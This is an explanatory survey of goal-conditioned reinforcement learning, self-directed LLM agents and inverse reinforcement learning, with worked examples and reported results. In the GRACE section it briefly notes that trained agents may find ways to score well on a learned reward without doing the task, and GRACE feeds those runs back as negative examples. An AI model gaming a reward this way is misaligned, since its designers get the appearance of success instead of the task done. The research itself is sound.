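Someone still has to decide which goals belong on the list and how to test whether the agent has achieved them. This is trivial on the grid but not in a kitchen. It is easy to test whether a robot's arm has reached a given position, but nearly all positions are pointless as goals, and a worthwhile goal such as "the kitchen is tidy" is much harder to test.

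### Learning from missed goals

An agent at the start of training learns very little from a test that returns only 1 or 0, because it nearly always fails. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from those failures. Suppose the robot has three moves to reach F, and it goes right to B, down to E and back up to B. It missed F, but its first two moves took it to E. The software therefore stores the run again with E as the goal, and the test now returns 1.

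*GCHR* (2025) gives the rule in symbols. Let $\phi(s)$ be the goal that state $s$ achieves. For a step at time $t$ in a run that ends at time $T$, the possible replacement goals are

$$\mathcal{G}_t = \{\phi(s_k) : t \le k \le T\}$$

The software picks one of these, substitutes it for the original goal and recomputes the reward. The new record is still true, because going right from A leads to B whatever the robot was aiming for. The Q-function must take the goal as an input, as $Q(s,a,g)$, and the learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

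Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had to move objects and was rewarded only for completing the task. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains why the replacement goals tend to come in a useful order. An unskilled agent reaches only easy outcomes, so it practises those first. As it improves, the outcomes it reaches by accident get closer to the ones its designers wanted.

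If the designers' goal is too far away, the agent may never reach it by random exploration. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of doing so falls exponentially with distance. If a route needs ten moves and one move in four is right at each step, random moves succeed about once in a million attempts. Relabelling can also teach the agent to repeat risky moves that worked only by luck, because it selects the runs in which they succeeded. The Decision Transformer had the same problem.

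### Returning before exploring

An agent can reach distant goals by returning to places it has already found and exploring from there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier algorithms did this badly for two reasons. One is *detachment*, where the algorithm loses track of a promising area. The other is *derailment*, where the agent keeps adding random actions on the way back to one, so it rarely arrives. If the way back takes 100 steps and 5% of actions are random, only about 0.6% of trips contain no random action.

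Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited and a route to each. It selects a state, returns to it without exploring along the way, then explores from there and adds any new states to the archive. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, compares this to turning on the lights in one room of a house, then in the adjacent rooms, until the whole house is lit.

In the main experiments, the agent returned to a state by restoring a saved copy of the simulator, then took random actions. The resulting routes were fixed lists of actions, which can fail if the game behaves slightly differently. So in a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy on these routes while adding randomness to the game. This kind of training usually starts from human demonstrations, but here it started from routes the agent had found itself.

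On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, Go-Explore's final policy scored 43,791 points on average, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for the average human. On Pitfall, it scored 6,954, slightly above the human average, while earlier algorithms scored nothing under the same conditions. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a chosen shelf, and two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames of training. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies it trained succeeded in 99% of trials.

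These results depend on how the software groups similar states into "cells", since it can't store every state. Giving each video frame its own cell makes the archive unmanageable, but if all frames share one cell, nothing counts as new. In most Atari experiments, a shrunken image of the screen determined the cell. When Ecoffet and colleagues instead defined cells by the character's room, position, level and keys, the score on Montezuma's Revenge rose about fortyfold to more than 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. The agent chose where to go, but people used their knowledge of the game to define which places counted as different. The game's score also influenced which routes the archive kept, so exploration wasn't independent of the designers' reward.

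### Choosing goals by learning progress

Hindsight relabelling doesn't settle which goal to practise next, and Go-Explore uses hand-written preferences for promising cells. An alternative is to practise the goals on which the agent is improving. If $C_t(g)$ is the agent's competence on goal $g$ at time $t$, usually its probability of success, then its *learning progress* over the last $N$ rounds of practice is

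$$LP_t(g) = C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)$$

The agent would ideally choose by future progress, but it can't measure that, so past progress stands in for it. Three goals show how the measure works:

| Goal | Earlier competence | Current competence | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An agent that picks goals in proportion to its progress on them will choose only goals it is getting better at. A rule that prefers medium difficulty may choose those goals too, but it would also keep choosing to predict coin tosses, where the success rate stays at 0.5. A rule that prefers novelty can get stuck on things that always change and that the agent can't control.

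Many systems use the absolute value of the difference, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 counts as much as an equal rise. The agent then goes back to skills it is losing.

Learning progress can't distinguish a hard goal that the agent hasn't begun to learn from an impossible one, so the agent must sometimes choose goals at random to find out. Estimates of progress are also noisy. If the agent estimates competence from ten attempts at a goal with a constant success rate of 0.5, two successive estimates will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. More attempts would reduce the noise, but an agent with thousands of goals doesn't have time for many attempts at each.

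### Predicting progress on goals the agent hasn't tried

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having a language model predict competence from the wording of the goal. The agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, trained with rewards in a text world called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, for example "Grow lion" in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. The agent must water the seed, feed the plant to the cow and then feed the cow to the lion, which takes at least ten actions, compared with two for picking up an object.

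Most of the almost 20 million combinations are impossible. For example, a scene may lack water, or the instruction may be to grow a desk. Of the 25,000 goals the researchers sampled for the main experiment, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore.

MAGELLAN adds a competence predictor to this agent:

1. A separately trained version of the language model reads the goal and the scene. A small network converts its internal representation into a probability of success.
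2. After each attempt, the software stores the goal and the result. It trains the predictor on recent results, raising the predicted probability for goals the agent reached and lowering it for goals it missed.
3. The software also keeps older copies of the predictor. The absolute difference between the current and the old prediction is the estimated progress.
4. The agent usually picks goals in proportion to this estimate. It picks the rest uniformly at random, a share that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

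Both copies of the predictor can give a probability for a goal the agent has never attempted. If the model represents growing carrots and growing cucumbers similarly, practice that raises the prediction for carrots also raises it for cucumbers. The estimated progress on cucumbers then goes up before the agent has tried to grow one.

The language model didn't initially represent the goals in a useful way. Gaven and colleagues found no visible grouping of the goals in its representations before training. Afterwards, similar goals lay close together, and the impossible ones were grouped partly by which object was missing. When they trained only the small network and left the language model unchanged, the agent never got beyond growing plants.

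The MAGELLAN paper compares its method with four other ways to estimate progress. The first regularly stops training to test every goal, which is accurate but takes 25,000 attempts to test 25,000 goals once each. The second tests only samples from groups of similar goals that an expert has defined. The other two need no extra attempts because they use only the results of normal practice. One tracks these results for each goal separately, and the other tracks them for each expert-defined group. The expert also put all the impossible goals in a group of their own, which greatly helped the agents that used the groups.

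In the main experiment, the researchers compared MAGELLAN with the two methods that use fewer resources and with uniformly random choice. They trained each agent for 500,000 attempts with each of eight random seeds. Among the agents without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. The agent with expert groups learned faster. When it explored at random, it picked a group first and so wasted far fewer attempts on impossible goals.

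They then tested the predictions on goals that hadn't appeared in training. These are the average gaps between predicted and actual success rates:

| Goal type | MAGELLAN | Each goal separately | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

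The perfect score for carnivores in the middle column is misleading because that method predicts zero for any goal it hasn't seen, and its agent never mastered carnivores. The other two methods overestimated how well the agent's skill with carnivores would carry over to new scenes.

When the researchers replaced all the goals during training, MAGELLAN adapted about as well as the expert groups if the agent was still learning something. If the agent had stopped making progress on everything, MAGELLAN's predictions didn't help it choose goals, and the expert groups helped it find new learnable goals sooner.

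MAGELLAN shows that an agent can find the rare learnable goals in a list full of impossible ones. But the agent doesn't invent goals. The researchers wrote the list, and the simulator checks each result. Learning progress also measures only whether a goal is learnable, so an agent with a longer list could spend its time mastering something useless. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled text world to open-ended learning in the real world.

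### Language models that set their own tasks

A language model can generate its own goals as text instead of choosing from a fixed list. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tried this with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. In each run, the agent read its notes, wrote itself a task, solved it by running code and saved a summary for the next run. A user could also suggest a task, which the agent could change or replace.

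The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them badly. Over several runs on its own, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that tested for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent also repeated tasks when it had not recorded that they were finished. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often reread the same ones repeatedly. Recording each task together with the actions and outcome produced the most varied tasks.

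They suggest that the model chose badly because its training had probably never included inventing tasks. Their evidence is qualitative, and they say that evaluating agents on self-generated tasks remains an open problem. A benchmark can't list the right answers in advance when the agent invents the tasks.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model and did not instruct it to generate tasks. They left 13 separate agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the agent's context, but the agent kept its own note files.

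The agents set themselves many goals. They climbed to the highest point, built towers, set up games of basketball and bowling, and tested how throwing worked. One planned to hop around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground. Another drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to find a shape it hadn't made yet.

The prompt still gave these agents some direction through a file that included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily", so these 13 runs alone can't show what the model would do without that description. Play also varied by model. When a language model rated the transcripts for signs of play, Opus 4.7 accumulated about five times the score of Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, over the first ten hours.

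Bowling and basketball clearly come from human culture, as the leap-year checker did. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This is a good argument that the agents learned new skills, but it doesn't show that their goals were original, because an agent can take the idea of bowling from human culture and still learn on the island how a particular rock rolls.

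To measure what the agents had learned, the researchers gave them four new tasks and compared them with 13 fresh agents. Both groups used the same model weights, so any difference had to come from the notes. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for fresh ones. Eight of the 13 experienced agents, but only two fresh ones, built more than two five-block towers, which requires making extra blocks by throwing the rock hard. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. On another task, building the tallest single tower, experience made little difference.

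Some of the knowledge was new even to the island's designers. Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if the agent throws it mid-jump. Without its notes on this technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point.

With no outside test, the agents had to judge their own success. One agent claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, later worked out that they had been too fast to be real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Others didn't catch their mistakes. One recorded a false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and built better towers after the researchers deleted it. The agent that drew a new figure every session had new goals each time, but novelty alone didn't lead it to learn one of the island's most useful skills, jumping onto a raised platform.

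### Invented games as programs

People also invent goals that can't be described as a target state. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked participants to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and make up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated each of the 98 resulting games by hand into a program. The program specifies what the player must do and how to score it, and may describe how to set up the room and when the game ends. An interpreter goes through a recording of someone's play, tracks each condition and outputs a score.

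In one game, the player throws a ball at a wall and catches it, scoring a point for each catch. A target state can't express this goal, because the player is holding the ball both before and after a successful throw. The program can specify that the player throws the ball, then the ball touches the wall, and then the player catches it. It can also count catches, which a yes-or-no test of the whole run can't do. Because programs consist of reusable parts, replacing the wall with a bin gives a different game. Five structures accounted for almost half of all structure occurrences in the 98 games, although half of the distinct structures appeared only once.

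Davidson and colleagues then built a system that generates new games. They trained a scoring function to prefer the human games to 100,352 damaged versions of them. A search program repeatedly altered or combined games and kept the best one in each of 2,000 categories, such as games with a certain mix of throwing and stacking. The human games filled only 47 of these categories. Like Go-Explore's archive, the categories preserve variety, but they contain goals instead of places.

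A hundred people rated human-made and generated games without knowing which was which. In categories that also contained a human-made game, the ratings of generated games didn't differ significantly from those of human-made ones. In categories without a human-made game, raters found the generated games about one point less fun and 1.4 points less human-like than human-made ones, on a five-point scale. In one of these generated games, the player has to throw golf balls into a bin but loses four points for every ball that lands there. The game is new and the interpreter can score it, but it makes little sense as a goal.

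A stricter scoring function wouldn't necessarily solve this. Games that scored higher on the function were rated more fun and human-like, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the function gives higher scores to games typical of the original collection, so this system can also drift towards copying what people have already done.

Translating goals into programs also leaves some goals out. The researchers excluded games that needed too much subjective judgement, and they don't see an obvious way to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program. Their system proposes goals but doesn't train an agent to pursue them, although the researchers suggest this as a next step. In a follow-up study of a ball-launching game, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues use such programs to infer which goal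 a player was demonstrating.

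## Inferring goals from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and goal recognition

An agent's goal is easiest to infer when the observer has a short list of possible goals. Suppose an observer sees an agent go left at a fork in a corridor. The agent's goal is either A, which is closer by the left branch, or B, which is closer by the right. Each step gives a reward of −1. If the goal is A, going left has a Q-value of −2 and going right has a Q-value of −4. If the goal is B, these values are swapped.

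To learn anything from this step, the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's goal produces its actions. If the agent always took the best action, one step would settle the question, but a single mistake later on could rule out every goal on the list. The usual assumption is that better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_g(s,b)}}$$

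Here $Q_g$ gives the Q-values for goal $g$, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 1, an agent heading for A goes left with probability 0.88, and an agent heading for B does so with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid g)\,P(g)$$

If A and B were equally likely at first, the first step raises the probability of A to 0.88, and a second step of the same kind raises it to 0.98. For a much more erratic agent, with β = 0.1, the first step would raise it only to 0.55.

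### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this calculation as a model of how people understand each other's actions. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares, and told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

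Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. In the simplest, the agent keeps one goal until it reaches it. In another, the agent may switch goals. A third allows a subgoal, such as posting a letter on the way home. They also tested a simple rule of thumb based only on the agent's latest step.

These versions give different results if the agent goes left at the fork and then right at a second fork with the same Q-values. If goals never change, the two steps cancel out and the probability of B returns to 0.5. If there is a 25% chance that the agent draws a new goal at random between the steps, the probability of B is 0.67. The rule of thumb uses only the second step and gives B a probability of 0.88.

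The version with changing goals matched people's ratings best, with β = 2 and a 25% chance that the goal changed after each action. People were unsure between two goals while the path was equally short for both, and became confident once it turned towards one of them. The model's probabilities followed the same pattern. The participants had a complete list of goals and could see the whole maze, so the experiment tests how people weigh evidence between known goals, but not how they come up with possible goals.

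An inferred goal also helps predict what the agent will do next. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper on the same approach, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used inferred goals to predict how an agent would act in new situations or after its surroundings changed.

### Goal recognition with a planner

Computing Q-values for every state is practical in a small maze but not in a warehouse with thousands of objects. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to use ordinary planning software instead. For each candidate goal, the planner runs twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If $O$ is the observed sequence and $c$ is the cost of a plan, then

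$$\frac{P(O \mid g)}{P(\text{not } O \mid g)} = e^{-\beta\,[\,c(g,\,O)\; -\; c(g,\,\text{not } O)\,]}$$

The observed actions are evidence against a goal if they are a high-cost way to reach it. In one example, an agent crosses an 11 × 11 grid with six possible goals. After six moves, the lowest-cost path to goal A that includes those moves has a cost of 11.2, compared with 8.1 for the lowest-cost path without them. For goal C, the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the observed moves have probability 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C.

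The agent was taking an indirect route to E. The most likely goals were A, B and C at first, then C and D, and finally E alone. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method considered only perfectly efficient agents, so it would have ruled out all six goals.

The method's speed depends on the planner. In one test, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the observer saw half of its actions. With a planner that always finds an optimal plan, recognition took about 24 minutes on average, and the true word was always among those ranked most likely. With a planner that stopped at the first plan it found, recognition took 53 seconds, but the true word was among those ranked most likely only 54% of the time. A third planner, which kept improving its plans until a four-minute limit, was as accurate as the first.

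The formula compares only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many plans there are. If four plans are equally good and one of them includes the observed actions, those actions should have probability 1/4, but the formula gives 1/2. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the observer knows the starting state.

### From a list of goals to a reward function

A list of possible goals doesn't help if the agent's real goal isn't on it, or if the agent is trading off several things, such as speed and safety. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead searches for a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing every reward function for which a given policy is optimal.

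Let $R$ be a list of rewards, one for each state. In each state, call the expert's action $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The expert's action is the best one if it leads to states at least as valuable as any other action does. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives, this means that for every other action $a$,

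$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0$$

with the inequality holding in every state. For the robot that goes right from square A on the six-square grid, it requires square B to be worth at least as much as square D.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition because it makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour and predicts nothing. IISc's slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe the standard remedy of adding a second objective for choosing among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, with a penalty on large rewards. Later methods choose differently, and most also allow for experts who make mistakes.

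### Matching features with a margin

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a car, the features might be time spent in the right-hand lane and number of collisions. The expected total reward of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ lists the policy's expected total of each feature. Two policies with the same totals earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance by matching the expert's feature totals, even if it doesn't know the expert's weights.

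The algorithm starts with any policy and repeats two steps. First, it finds the weights, limited to a fixed overall size, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. Then it solves the planning problem for those weights and adds the resulting policy to those already found. It stops when the margin is close to zero.

Suppose trips last 10 seconds, and the expert spends 8 of them in the right-hand lane with no collisions.

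1. The first policy spends 5 seconds in the right-hand lane and has 3 collisions. The best weights are 0.71 for the lane and −0.71 for collisions.
2. Planning with those weights gives a policy that spends all 10 seconds in the right-hand lane and never crashes.
3. The expert now has to beat both policies, so the weights become −0.51 and −0.86. Planning gives a policy that avoids the right-hand lane completely and never crashes.
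4. Using the second policy on 80% of trips and the third on 20% gives an average of 8 seconds and no collisions, the same as the expert.

The weight on the lane changed from positive to negative along the way, so neither set of weights is a good guess at what the expert wants. The final mixture also doesn't drive like the expert on any single trip. Abbeel and Ng prove only that the learner does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward function, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover that function.

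Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff and colleagues, requires the expert's route to score better than other routes, by a larger margin the more they differ from it. In Oh's version of the formula, each demonstration also has a slack term that lets it fall short of the margin for a penalty, so one odd route doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

### Probabilities over rewards and over routes

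In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir applied the fork calculation to reward functions. If $R$ is a possible reward function and $Q_R$ gives the Q-values of an agent that acts optimally for it, then

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R(s_i,b)}}$$

Suppose the observer of the grid considers two reward functions equally likely. Both put 2 on square D, but the first puts 10 on C and the second puts 2. With a discount of 0.9 and β = 1, a first step to the right has probability 0.999 under the first function and 0.45 under the second. Seeing that step raises the probability of the first function to 0.69.

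There are infinitely many reward functions, so the algorithm can't score them all. It changes one reward slightly, recalculates the Q-values, and then keeps or undoes the change with a probability that depends on how well the new rewards explain the data. After many rounds, the reward functions it has visited form a sample from the posterior distribution. The user gets a range of plausible reward functions instead of one, but the range also depends on the choice of prior.

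Maximum entropy IRL assigns probabilities to entire routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the distribution over routes that matches the expert's average features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have predictable effects, the probability of a route $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\tau}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{w \cdot f_{\tau'}}}$$

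where $f_\tau$ lists the route's total features. Finding the weights means maximising the log-probability of the demonstrated routes, $L(w) = \sum_i \log P(\tau_i \mid w)$. For the average demonstration, the slope of this objective is

$$\tilde{f} - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid w)\, f_\tau$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the expert's average. So the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the expert has more of than the model predicts.

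Suppose 75 of 100 drivers take a motorway and 25 take a back road, and the only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the back road. With a weight of zero, the model predicts an even split. The drivers' average feature value is 0.75 but the model's is 0.5, so the weight increases until it reaches log 3, or about 1.1, where the model predicts that 75% take the motorway. If the observer assumed that drivers always take the best route, only a reward that makes the two roads equally good could explain this split.

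Ziebart and colleagues developed the method for real driving data, which is noisy and imperfect. They used the same probabilities to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a route. This again uses a list of possible goals, with route preferences learned from data.

When actions have random outcomes, the simplest extension of this formula multiplies each route's weight by the probability of its outcomes, which treats a lucky result as if the agent had chosen it. On the version of the grid where C gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and D always gives 2, this predicts that the robot goes right 99.7% of the time, although going down gives a higher reward on average. The Decision Transformer has the same flaw. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids it by letting each action depend only on what the agent knows so far, and predicts that the robot goes right 27% of the time. *A Primer on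 Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls this method the most popular form of IRL.

These early methods needed people to choose the features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn its own features but produces a reward function that is much harder to interpret.

### Discriminators and soft Q-values

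Ho and Ermon's GAIL, from 2016, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner gets rewards for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. If training succeeds, the learner behaves like the expert and the discriminator gives every pair the same score, so it no longer provides a useful reward.

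Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, builds a reward into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $D$ is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. If $e^{f}$ is 0.8 and the learner takes the action with probability 0.2, $D$ is 0.8. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere, so $f = \log \pi$. This means $f$ still contains information at the end of training, but it mixes the reward for an action with the expected future reward. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward for the state and a term for the change in expected future reward. Fu and colleagues proved that, in some environments with deterministic transitions, this recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state.

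Inverse soft Q-learning, or IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021), needs only one network, which learns Q-values. Define the soft value of a state as $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Any set of Q-values then implies both a policy and a reward:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

If going right from square A has a Q-value of 9 and square B has a soft value of 10, the reward for the move is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Without the discount, this is the formula that Blondel and colleagues used to turn a next-token model into a reward function. Training maximises

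$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The first term raises the implied reward on the expert's steps, and the second stops the algorithm from simply raising every Q-value. The function φ, for example $\varphi(x) = x - x^2/4$, discourages extreme rewards. Without it, so that $\varphi(x) = x$, the objective reduces to the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is behaviour cloning.

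### The planning problem inside each step

| Method | Input besides demonstrations | Repeated step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Features, transitions | Find the weights with the largest margin, then plan for them | A mixture of policies |
| Bayesian IRL | Prior over rewards, transitions | Change a reward, plan again, keep or undo the change | A sample of plausible rewards |
| Maximum entropy | Features, transitions | Predict average features, then adjust the weights | A reward function and a policy |
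| Adversarial | An environment to act in | Update the discriminator, then improve the policy | A policy and, in AIRL, a reward function |
| Inverse soft Q-learning | None, if it works offline | Adjust Q-values on recorded steps | Q-values, which imply a policy and a reward function |

The first three methods have to solve a new planning problem each time they adjust the reward, to predict how an agent with the new reward would behave. On a six-square grid this takes almost no time. But if training a robot for one reward function takes five hours, 500 adjustments take more than three months.

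Adversarial methods improve the policy only a little between updates of the discriminator, so they never solve the whole planning problem at once. They still must run the policy in the environment, which can be slow on a real robot and dangerous in a real car.

Inverse soft Q-learning avoids the inner problem because the policy follows directly from the Q-values. It can work offline, from recordings alone. Other offline methods learn a world model from the recordings and plan inside it, which requires no further interaction with the real environment but still takes a lot of computation. All of these methods have trouble with actions that the expert never took. If nobody in the recordings drove off the road, the data don't show what happens when someone does, so the learned values for that action are guesses.

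### Copying actions or recovering a reward

Behaviour cloning skips all of this work, and it may be enough if the learner only has to repeat a task under the same conditions. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025) note in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* that it can work well in practice but does badly in situations that differ from those in the demonstrations.

Suppose the robot watches an expert go right twice, and then someone builds a wall between squares B and C on the grid. A robot that copied the expert goes to B and pushes against the wall, but one that learned the rewards of 10 on C and 2 on D can plan a new route. It goes from B through E and F to C, because C is worth more than D even with the detour.

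This works only if the learned reward captures the demonstrator's goal. The same demonstration also fits a reward for moving right, and a robot with that reward would push against the wall too. GAIL is closer to cloning because its main output is a policy, but it learns by acting and so gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

### Rewards as code

When a neural network represents a reward, its user can't tell from the network whether it rewards reaching C or moving right. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model write the reward function as a Python program. The language model gets no description of the task, only recordings of an expert and of an agent that acts at random.

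1. The language model looks at some of the expert's recordings and writes several candidate programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. The software scores each program with AIRL's objective, which is high if the program gives high values to expert states and low values to the others.
3. The language model receives a program, some states that it scored badly and the values it gave them, and writes an improved version. The software keeps the best programs and repeats this step.
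4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train an agent on the best program. The agent's runs go into the set of negative examples, since they may have found ways to score well without doing the task.

The main tests used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, where the fourth step's extra data turned out to be unnecessary. These are success rates for agents after training, with GAIL and an agent that had the true reward for comparison:

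| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Pick up an object by location | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

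Eight demonstrations are very few, but GRACE had an advantage over GAIL in this comparison. Its programs read a table listing the type and colour of every object, while the GAIL discriminator had to work from pictures. For both methods, Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each expert run as a positive example, because a run in BabyAI ends when the agent succeeds. This turns the problem into recognising a finished task, which is much easier than finding a reward that weighs several things against each other. The researchers added the two tasks marked "new" in case the language model had been trained on the public ones. On one of the new tasks, GRACE did far worse than the true reward.

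Results were mixed on simulated walking robots, where the state is a list of numbers. Using the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, GRACE scored 6,085 on a four-legged robot, compared with 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL, which each had 200 demonstrations. On a humanoid robot, GRACE scored 5,921, while GAIL and AIRL both scored about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. GRACE made about 2,000 calls to the language model for each robot.

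A reward program can be correct and still give an agent too little guidance to learn the task. This happened with an early version on the two-door task, where the agent got stuck. The researchers then asked the language model to rewrite the reward so that it rises steadily along the expert's path, and the agent learned the task. A person can read such a program and see which terms describe the goal and which are only hints, but the program as a whole is no longer a description of just what the expert wants.

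### Demonstrators with habits

A softmax model treats every departure from the best action as random noise, but people's departures often follow a pattern. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, give the example of someone who walks either to a grocery in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the grocery are equally short, but this person always starts north because that way goes through a park. If they set off east, they are probably going to work, but an observer who considers only the length of the route can't tell which destination they have in mind.

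GRAIL uses behaviour cloning, GAIL or AIRL to learn one policy for each candidate goal from recordings of the agent pursuing that goal. Given the start of a new path, it compares each policy's predicted actions with the observed ones and chooses the goal with the smallest average squared difference. It does no planning at this stage. Even the AIRL version uses only the learned policy, not the reward.

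Elhadad and colleagues reproduced the walking example on a 9 × 9 grid with two goals. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time from the first 20–40% of the path. A baseline that had learned Q-values for each goal through its own trial and error did no better than chance. This result was almost guaranteed, because in this test the habit alone is enough to identify the goal from the first step.

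A harder test had six goals and showed the observer 30% of the path. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications:

| Demonstrator | Q-value baseline | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes shortest paths | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Makes needless turns before each move | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Cloning was the worst method for efficient demonstrators and the best for inefficient ones. It was also by far the fastest to train, taking about 5 seconds per goal from seven demonstrations, while GAIL took 60, AIRL 240 and the baseline about 300. The inefficient demonstrators always made the same needless turns, which are easy to copy, so cloning's advantage might be smaller with people, whose detours vary. Cloning also did best in tests on a simulated robot arm with random noise in its actions.

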